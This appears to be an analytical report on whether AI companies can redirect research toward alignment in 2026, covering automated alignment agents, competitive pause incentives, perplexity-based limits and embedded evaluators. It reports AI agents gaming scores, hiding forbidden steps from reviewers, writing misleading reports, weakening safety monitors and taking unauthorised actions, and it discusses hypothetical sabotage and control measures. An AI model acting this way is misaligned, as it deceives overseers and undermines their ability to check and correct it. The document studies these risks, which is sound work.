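*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems, with five agents working for up to 48 hours on each of ten kinds of failure, including deception, prompt injection and flattery of the user's opinions. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The agents shared a forum and a ranking of all methods so far, which let them build on each other's work.

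The researchers designed the scoring to make cheating difficult. They tested each model on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the distance to a perfect score on three benchmarks, the average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. Agents therefore gained little by doing well on two benchmarks and neglecting the third. The researchers also used a benchmark the agents never saw to check whether the improvement carried over.

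The agents' best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on the unseen benchmarks, and most of the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. On all seven, the agents produced a method that beat the best human one, after about six hours on average.

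This doesn't show that the agents were better researchers. The people had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, some of which would have scored well by luck. But the agents were much cheaper. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting chips, at the study's estimate of $4 an hour per agent. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour the study paid.

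The experiment that came closest to a company's real work used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model came close to the alignment scores of the version that Anthropic released. This suggests that agents could find a promising remedy for a failure within days, once a company can measure that failure. It doesn't show that agents could replace Anthropic's normal alignment training, because the scores covered only the ten failures.

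It is less clear how much human guidance agents need. Chen and colleagues found that agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instead found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. This may be because Chen's agents started with benchmarks that people had selected and checked, while the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* were trying to create benchmarks. The best use of specialists' time may therefore be deciding what agents should measure. That choice matters because Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

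Wen and colleagues write that alignment research at Anthropic has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If the same is true at other companies, AI agents could take on many of the measurable problems on the first day of an emergency, years before newcomers could catch up with the specialists. That is a strong reason to rely on agents, provided that people can trust their work.

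### Who would check the results?

An agent's report can be misleading even when nothing in it is false. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". But its final report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all, so someone had to read the agents' working notes to find out what they had done.

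Specialists may not have time to check all the agents' results. If each specialist ran 10 agents, and each agent produced one result a day that took an hour to check, checking alone would take each specialist 10 hours a day. Agents could do some of the checking, but *Aligning Autoresearch* found that they were poor at locating where another agent had exploited its scoring system.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a more fundamental objection. Researchers use substitutes for a real catastrophe, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much the results reveal about a model as a whole. This judgement is hard to check, and both people and agents will make systematic errors in it. Agents' errors are likely to be harder to spot, because copies of one model share the same training and blind spots. A company could therefore conclude that a dangerous model was safe even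 if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each of 10 reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If they make mistakes independently, the chance that all 10 miss it is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in 10 million. If they are copies of one model that all miss the same flaws, the chance is still 20%. Human reviewers also share training and assumptions, so the chance that they all miss it lies somewhere in between.

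Companies can reduce these risks. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, so that it couldn't invent a better explanation afterwards. A separate monitor compared the paper with the code. A company could also use reviewer models from different developers, which would probably share fewer blind spots.

Another option is to have specialists check a random sample. If 5% of 1,000 results contained a serious error and specialists checked 60, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty result. The company would then know it had a problem, but not which unchecked results were wrong. The method also assumes that specialists can recognise errors. They usually can if the question is whether a model scored 90% on a test, but perhaps not if it is whether the test measures honesty. The replies to the objection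 are therefore convincing for measurable failures, where the agents already do well, but much weaker for conceptual questions.

### What if the agents are misaligned?

A company in an AI emergency may have reason to distrust the models it would ask for help. Most agents in Chen and colleagues' study followed the rules, but monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and may have missed other cases. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer.

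More serious cases have occurred in everyday work. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI, according to an incident report OpenAI published on 20 October. Using many agents together could worsen the problem. Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

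Defenders of automated research can reply that an agent doesn't have to be fully trustworthy to be useful. A bank counts the money so that it doesn't have to assume every cashier is honest. Similarly, a company can keep an agent away from the test data, record everything it does, and have a different model train and score the result. These precautions work best against ordinary cheating. An agent acting to protect its own goals might do most tasks properly and sabotage only the few that threatened those goals, which would be hard to distinguish from experiments that failed by chance.

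Researchers could also lose access to the agents in an emergency, as OpenAI's researchers did in its September pause. In a survey described by EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher would rather give up 40% of the team's staff than lose its best coding agents. Shutting the agents down could therefore feel like losing a large part of the workforce just when the company needed more people.

A company that suspected its newest model of sabotaging the work might still be able to use an older model that it trusted. METR's pilot gives a rough idea of how much this would slow the work, since people with Opus 4.6 took almost twice as long as those with Fable 5. That delay would be serious, but tolerable given the risk of sabotage.

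### When alignment research improves capabilities

Even if people and agents do everything they are asked, their work might mainly make models more capable. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that this has happened before. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on this method, which also made models much more useful. Human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

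Another example is WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, persuaded by one argument for treating it as alignment work, that a model that can check its facts would be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI development. The essay concludes that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

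Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, has defended that work. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. He has also argued that if researchers had avoided human feedback, people would have underestimated AI for longer and later progress would have been more abrupt. The essay's reply is that work done earlier usually lets people do more later, and that the same argument could justify speeding up almost anything.

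Neither side can test what would have happened otherwise, but the examples show that a project can be useful for alignment and still speed up AI development. This is more likely for the work that newcomers could start soonest. A test for cheating on programming tasks helps a company build both a more honest model and a better programming product, while a proof that a training method can reward deception is much harder to sell. Agents that can improve a model's honesty score overnight could also be set to improve its programming score. Companies are already building research agents for capabilities, so using them for alignment may add little to this danger, though the essay questions arguments that someone else would have done the work anyway.

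An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests one way to tell alignment research from capabilities research. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities such as mathematics, and tracked those abilities separately from safety scores. A company could also question any alignment project that raised capability scores a lot but safety scores only a little. This would not settle every case, since a good project may raise both, but it would catch some capabilities research that a manager had relabeled as alignment.

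OpenAI's count of contributions to safety and alignment, converted into weeks of work, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, a larger absolute increase than in any other research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the July attack. This is some of the best evidence so far that an AI company can substantially increase its safety research within a year. But OpenAI describes the count as a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, and it combines alignment with other safety work. It also doesn't show how much of the increase went to questions that an ordinary product team would not have studied.

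## Will a company keep its resources on safety while rivals continue?

OpenAI's safety work grew in 2026, partly because of the July attack. The company could shrink it again, and would have a strong reason to if a rival were about to release a better model. OpenAI had earlier made a large public promise of resources for safety, in a year without an emergency, and reportedly broke it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

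In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI gave it four years and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because it didn't cover compute the company obtained later. Suppose the company had secured 100 units. The team would get 20 units over four years, or 5 a year on average. If the company's total use then grew to 300 units a year, the team's share would be less than 2%.

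The team apparently didn't get even that much compute. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its compute had never come close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

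Most of this account comes from people who had left or didn't give their names, and a company can have good reasons to refuse a request for chips. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing how much compute the team used, as Anthropic did for its safety work in 2026. Still, the episode is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a company will reserve compute for alignment research when outsiders can't check, and OpenAI did poorly.

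### Reorganising the safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since then. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team set up in 2024. OpenAI described the team's job as helping staff and the public understand the company's mission, so alignment research probably lost less than it did when Superalignment ended. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left by August, Axios reported.

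In July OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

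OpenAI argues that integration brings safety into decisions earlier. A safety researcher who helps plan an RL run can fix a badly designed task before the model learns to exploit it. A separate team might see the model only after training, when a correction could take weeks. OpenAI's alignment work after the July attack fits this argument, since much of it applied known techniques at more stages of training.

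The drawback is that one person is now responsible both for improving models and for deciding when safety should delay them. A separate safety team has its own leader to argue for staff and chips, although Superalignment had two prominent leaders and still lacked resources. An integrated team could be safer from cuts if it had a fixed budget that the head of research couldn't spend on anything else.

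In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that senior staff in existing teams each take responsibility for one kind of risk, which nobody disputes. The dispute is about whether the original team still exists.

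The new arrangement didn't stop OpenAI from recognising a danger. In early August, about a week after the reported change, the company concluded after only a few days of tests that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Divided responsibility would be a bigger problem for a danger that spans several subjects, such as a model that could use its hacking skills to gain control of its own training.

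### Why each company may prefer to continue

Even a company whose leaders want to protect safety research has to consider its rivals. Axios described AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

In an example with invented numbers, two companies compete for a market worth 100 units. They get 50 each if both redirect their resources to safety or both continue capabilities research. If only one continues, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A serious accident would cost each company 200, whichever of them caused it. The chance of an accident is 5% if both redirect, and each company that continues adds 10 percentage points.

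| | B redirects | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A redirects | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets −10, B gets 50 |
| A continues | A gets 50, B gets −10 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both redirect, for example, each expects 50 from the market and loses 5% of 200, which leaves 40. If A continues alone, it expects 80 from the market and loses 15% of 200, which leaves 50.

Company A does better by continuing, whether or not Company B redirects. If B redirects, A gets 50 instead of 40, and if B continues, A gets 0 instead of −10. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 0, although each would get 40 if both redirected.

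A company that continues gains 30 units in the market and adds 20 to its own expected losses from an accident. It also adds 20 to its rival's expected losses and some amount to everyone else's, but it doesn't bear those losses itself.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous the company thinks its work is. If its executives put the loss from an accident at 400 instead of 200, continuing would add 40 to the company's expected losses, and redirecting would be the better choice even if the rival continued. A company may therefore continue because of competitive pressure or because it isn't very worried, and an outsider who sees only the decision can't tell which.

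### What would change the choice

Liability would make a company pay for harm to others. If A had to pay 150 in damages for any accident it caused by continuing, continuing would cost it another 15 on average. Continuing was only 10 better than redirecting, so A would now redirect. But courts can collect only what a company owns, and they act after the accident, so liability is a weak deterrent against a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company.

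A government could instead fine companies that continued after being told to stop. The fine would have to be large enough to make up for the chance of not being caught. If continuing were worth 10 to a company and inspectors caught one company in four, the fine would have to be more than 40. Better inspection would allow a lower fine. A rule also means companies don't have to trust each other, as the limits on CFCs did for the chemical companies that tested substitutes together.

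Verification alone does not change the payoffs in the table, so a company that can see its rival redirecting still gains by continuing. But verification lets companies make conditional promises. Suppose the numbers in the table cover three months, and each company agrees to redirect until it catches the other cheating. A year of cooperation is worth 160 to each. If a company cheats and is caught after three months, it gets 50 and then nothing, because both companies then continue. If it hides the cheating for nine months, it gets 150, which is still less than 160. A company gains by cheating only if it stays hidden for the whole year. An agreement with a known end date is weaker, because neither company can punish cheating in the last three months.

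Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats embedded evaluators as the key to verification. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its employees, much as some bank supervisors do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for its rivals. They could check whether a company had slowed down and what it did with the people and chips it had freed. In August 2026, OpenAI moved most of the chips it took from Astra to RL work on other models, which a count of its total chips would not have shown.

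A large lead over rivals reduces what a company loses by redirecting. If A's models were so good that most customers would wait, it might lose 15 in the market by redirecting alone, instead of 30. That 15 is less than the 20 in expected losses it would avoid. But a company three months ahead could redirect for only about three months before its rivals drew level. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

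A good reputation for safety could have a similar effect. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He is describing his own company's influence, so his account calls for some caution, but the effect is plausible where talented researchers are scarce. It would be weaker for a practice that costs billions in lost sales.

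### Employees' pay and careers

The people who would have to support a pause also have money at stake. AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, and an engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $400,000 if a long pause cut the company's value by a fifth. Executives usually own more. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A pause just before such a sale would be especially expensive.

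Career incentives also make it harder to keep staff on safety. A capabilities engineer builds a reputation by helping to train successful models, and a year on alignment research might look like a gap to the next employer. If the pause was long, the engineer could also take valuable knowledge to a rival that was still training models. The company would lose the engineer, and its rival would speed up.

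Some employees would leave if their company didn't slow down. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned rather than contribute to what Coxon saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it hadn't paused. Employees who would leave are probably a minority, but they include many of the experienced alignment researchers a company would need in an emergency.

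### Will companies use their AI agents for alignment?

Several companies plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research on later systems. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, doubts that companies will spend enough on this. Dickens points out that they already employ many people who could do alignment research, but assign most of their researchers to capabilities. If competition justifies this now, it will also justify having the AI systems work mostly on capabilities. The leading company will probably still be only a few months ahead, and can keep saying that it has no time to spare.

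A company could answer that present models aren't dangerous enough to require such a sacrifice, and that it will change its priorities when they are. Dickens would find this more convincing if companies prioritized safety over capabilities today. A promise to behave differently later is hard to test, and the Superalignment promise is a reason to doubt it.

Another reply is that the share going to safety may not have to rise. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and assigns 50 of them, or 5%, to alignment. If AI agents later did the work of 100,000 researchers, the same 5% would equal 5,000 researchers. Capabilities research would grow just as much, but it may run short of compute sooner because it needs larger experiments, so alignment could keep up without a larger share. This argument holds only if alignment doesn't become much harder as models improve, which Dickens's critics can't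 guarantee.

Anthropic's figures from the summer of 2026 fit Dickens's prediction fairly well. Claude was soon leading about a quarter of the company's research and development work, but safety received only about 6% of the compute. Many safety experiments need little compute, but even allowing for that, the figures don't suggest that capable agents had changed the company's priorities by then.

### From Anthropic's February change to "Pacing the Frontier"

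In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its power to control them. The change came in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. In the new policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

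In the payoff table, the risk falls whenever one company redirects, which leaves out this possibility. Suppose instead that A is careful and B is careless. If A redirects, B takes the lead, and the chance of an accident stays at 25%. A has given up 30 units in the market without making anyone safer. If Anthropic is right about its rivals, pausing alone could be a mistake even for a company that cared only about safety.

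But any company can use the same argument. If every company believes it is more careful than its rivals, none will pause. Anthropic responded by seeking a pause that would bind every company, and in June it became the first leading AI company to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide.

On 28 July, employees of several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The next day, Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the statement, which by then had 1,224 signatures.

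The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing the automation of AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't call for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and found that they wanted the option to slow down later.

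A company gives up little by signing such a statement, because someone else has to act first. It still matters that senior people at rival companies publicly agreed that they lacked a way to slow down together and check that everyone had done so. Almost a quarter of the first signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests that some of them saw a risk to their careers.

### Anthropic's August argument and its own pause

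In mid-August Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. The company argued that it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. In February it had made a different argument, warning that a pause by one company could make things worse.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents reported in late July. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

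The pause and the August argument can be consistent, since a company may stop training to install safeguards and then argue that it can continue safely with them in place. But the public learned of the pause only afterwards, so anyone who read the argument in August had an incomplete picture of what the company was doing.

Anthropic also built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment. About 150 product engineers had moved to security work since April, a substantial redirection that began months before the July incidents. But product engineers can do security work without learning a new scientific field, so the move is weaker evidence about redirecting staff to alignment research.

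OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026 without an agreement, which the payoff table doesn't predict. The pauses were short and partial, and they probably overlapped, so neither company gave its rival much of an advantage. Both companies also had to repair systems that had just failed, and could have lost customers if more incidents followed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down.

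### Calls for a slowdown in September

In early September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI released Astra, a major advance, that same week. It also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

In the call of 12 September, Amodei gave a reason for slowing down now rather than earlier. Companies would have had little use for a pause when people proposed one in 2023, Amodei wrote, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own in any serious way. The models of 2026 can do both, so researchers can study the problem directly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. This is a better argument for redirection than for a pause alone, since the time helps only if people use it for alignment research.

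The plan had three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Amodei warned that some kinds of agreement between companies are legally difficult and need government support. The wartime penicillin companies had also needed government support.

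The US government was unenthusiastic. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, argued that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. The same payoff table applies to countries as to companies, but verification would be much harder. The United States could still slow down while it was ahead, but officials who think that losing the lead would outweigh everything else will not want to use up that lead.

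Critics also doubted the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives worsen the risks, but opposed letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accused technology companies of publicly asking for rules while paying lobbyists to oppose them. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

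If Bores is right about the lobbying, that lobbying is stronger evidence of what OpenAI wanted than its public statements, because audits would help companies slow down together. OpenAI could reply that it prefers one national standard to many state ones, or that a particular bill was badly written. State lawmakers weren't waiting, and in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a warning shot.

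### A limit based on perplexity

In late November Pachocki proposed measuring how far companies had gone by using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of writing. A lower score is better. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If that mean is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as though the model were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call pretraining loss.

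Under one proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores to start the process, although this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a better basis for a limit than compute, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

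On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on this idea. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise the limits as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control over the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

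Altman and Brockman also wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked the idea that the head of a leading AI company needed someone else to slow it down. Landymore is right that OpenAI can slow its own work, but it can't control its rivals, and a limit on every company would hurt its competitive position less than stopping alone.

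The proposal to let a company pass a limit only by showing that its safeguards work has one important advantage over a pause of fixed length. During a fixed pause, a company gains nothing by finishing its safety research early. Under the proposal, the company that makes the fastest progress on safety can continue first, so competition would draw people and compute into safety research. Competition would also tempt companies to produce evidence that merely looks good, so someone independent would have to judge it.

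### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's pretraining loss and offered to work on shared measures. He also listed three weaknesses of a limit based on loss.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply to the idea of an AI speed limit, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

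Companies could also cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had raised the same problem two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and suggested that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. A small gap like this can raise perplexity a lot. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8, and its maker trains it to give one word in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one in eight. Its perplexity rises to about 9, although it predicts the other 99 words as well as before.

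A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also includes Kaplan's point that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better ways to train models, then advance quickly as soon as the limit rose.

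Kaplan would therefore also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues similarly thought that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other proposals, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules. Pachocki had also wanted other measurements alongside perplexity and had acknowledged that it misses progress made after pretraining, so the two companies disagree less than the headlines suggest. Using more measures would make cheating harder, but agreeing on them would take longer.

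### What Anthropic did while its rivals continued

Amodei's essay of 30 November also proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and a limit on the general pace of progress. Amodei still considered a complete halt neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But the essay said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

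Without waiting for the law, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next models from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to protect their weights better and improve their alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no incident forced the delay, and that the company will extend it if its progress by January is too slow.

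Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders. This answers part of Dickens's doubt, since Anthropic was reassigning people it could have used to compete. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so at least one rival was still moving fast.

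Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the field, during which it won't use the model for research on improving later ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the aim is to slow the process by which AI builds better AI. If a new generation took three months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 15%, and by less if researchers kept working with the previous model. But the rule seems to let alignment researchers use the new model from the first day, which would give them a small head start.

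Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. Six weeks is still a short time for capabilities engineers to learn alignment research. How much they contribute will depend largely on whether Anthropic keeps them on that research once pretraining begins, even if a rival has caught up by then.

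## What preparation would make redirection faster?

Anthropic's six-week delay would be more useful if nobody had to spend the first two weeks deciding who should work on what. Most proposals for preparing a company have it make such decisions before an emergency. Each removes a different delay in redirecting research, but none helps if the company's leaders don't want to redirect it.

### A pause role for every employee

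One proposal is to give every employee a "pause role", a safety team or project to join if the company stops training its strongest models. An engineer who normally builds reinforcement learning tasks, for example, might switch to testing whether models cheat. Assigning these roles in advance would remove the delay after the order to stop, when managers would otherwise be matching people to teams and arguing over who gets the best people.

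Many employees, such as those who keep servers running or clean data, would hardly need a new role because their job is much the same whatever the servers and data are for. Researchers would have to change the most, and their best assignment depends on what has gone wrong. They would be needed on security if weights were stolen, or on interpretability if a model seemed to be hiding its aims. A company could therefore give each researcher two pause roles, one for each kind of emergency.

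A list of names takes little effort to draw up, but it leaves the newcomers untrained. If they spent two weeks a year with their pause team, they would learn its tools, and the team would find out who was unsuited to the work while there was still time to replace them. Letting people choose their role would also keep some of the self-selection that a company loses when it moves a whole department.

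### A ready list of projects

A project list removes the next delay, which is finding useful work for all these people. Each entry would give a question, a supervisor, the model and chips needed, and the result that would count as failure. The list would also help avoid a repeat of the small, scattered COVID-19 drug trials. A company could keep experiment designs on file and adapt them in an emergency, as the RECOVERY researchers adapted an older trial's design.

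A compute reserve for safety research is useful only if it is in systems secure enough for the most dangerous model and other teams can't claim it. When OpenAI restricted Astra, alignment experiments had to wait while most of the freed chips went to other models.

AI agents need a list too. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan from early 2025 by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, warned that companies suddenly given powerful AI assistance would waste much of it, because very few people had thought deeply about how to evaluate safety work. In later experiments, agents did much better on problems with careful scoring systems than on open-ended ones, which supports his warning. The most valuable item on the list may therefore be a well-tested benchmark, which takes people a long time to build but is ready for agents to use on the first day. A list would not add supervisors, though, so companies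 would probably still run out of them first.

### Triggers, and who may stop work

A trigger is a result, fixed in advance, that obliges a company to act. It prevents arguments about whether the evidence is bad enough. OpenAI's framework did this for Astra in August 2026. But stopping work doesn't move anyone to safety research, so the trigger should also move staff into their pause roles.

Whoever measures the risk shouldn't be the person who would lose most if work stopped. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single project to build AI with human-level abilities, recommends a monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. This team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage of development. The paper also recommends detailed response plans for particular events, such as the theft of a model's weights or the discovery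 of an unacceptable risk.

The trigger should name one person who may stop a training run, a deputy for when that person is asleep, and someone else who decides when the run may restart. Otherwise an engineer who sees an alarm on a Saturday night may wait until Monday for permission to stop the run.

False alarms give a company a reason to weaken its triggers. A company that runs a test every week, with a 2% chance of a false alarm each time, can expect about one false alarm a year. If every alarm moved 400 people for a month, executives would soon want a less sensitive test. A two-stage response would be better. An alarm would stop only the affected training run for three days, and people would move only if a second team confirmed the result.

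A company can still rewrite a trigger that becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it withdrew its promise to stop. Clymer suggests that companies agree on triggers with each other beforehand, which would make it harder for one to back out quietly.

### Evaluators who already have access

If a company called in outside experts after an accident, it would first have to negotiate a contract, check their backgrounds and give them equipment. They would then need time to learn how its systems work. Embedded evaluators have already been through all this, so on the first day they could start checking whether the emergency is real. Later they could help judge whether it is over.

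Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of employees. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

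OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. One is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their own controls, and whether anyone would notice a model reasoning about doing so. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its announcement of the pilot. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

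The argument for letting outsiders in so early is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

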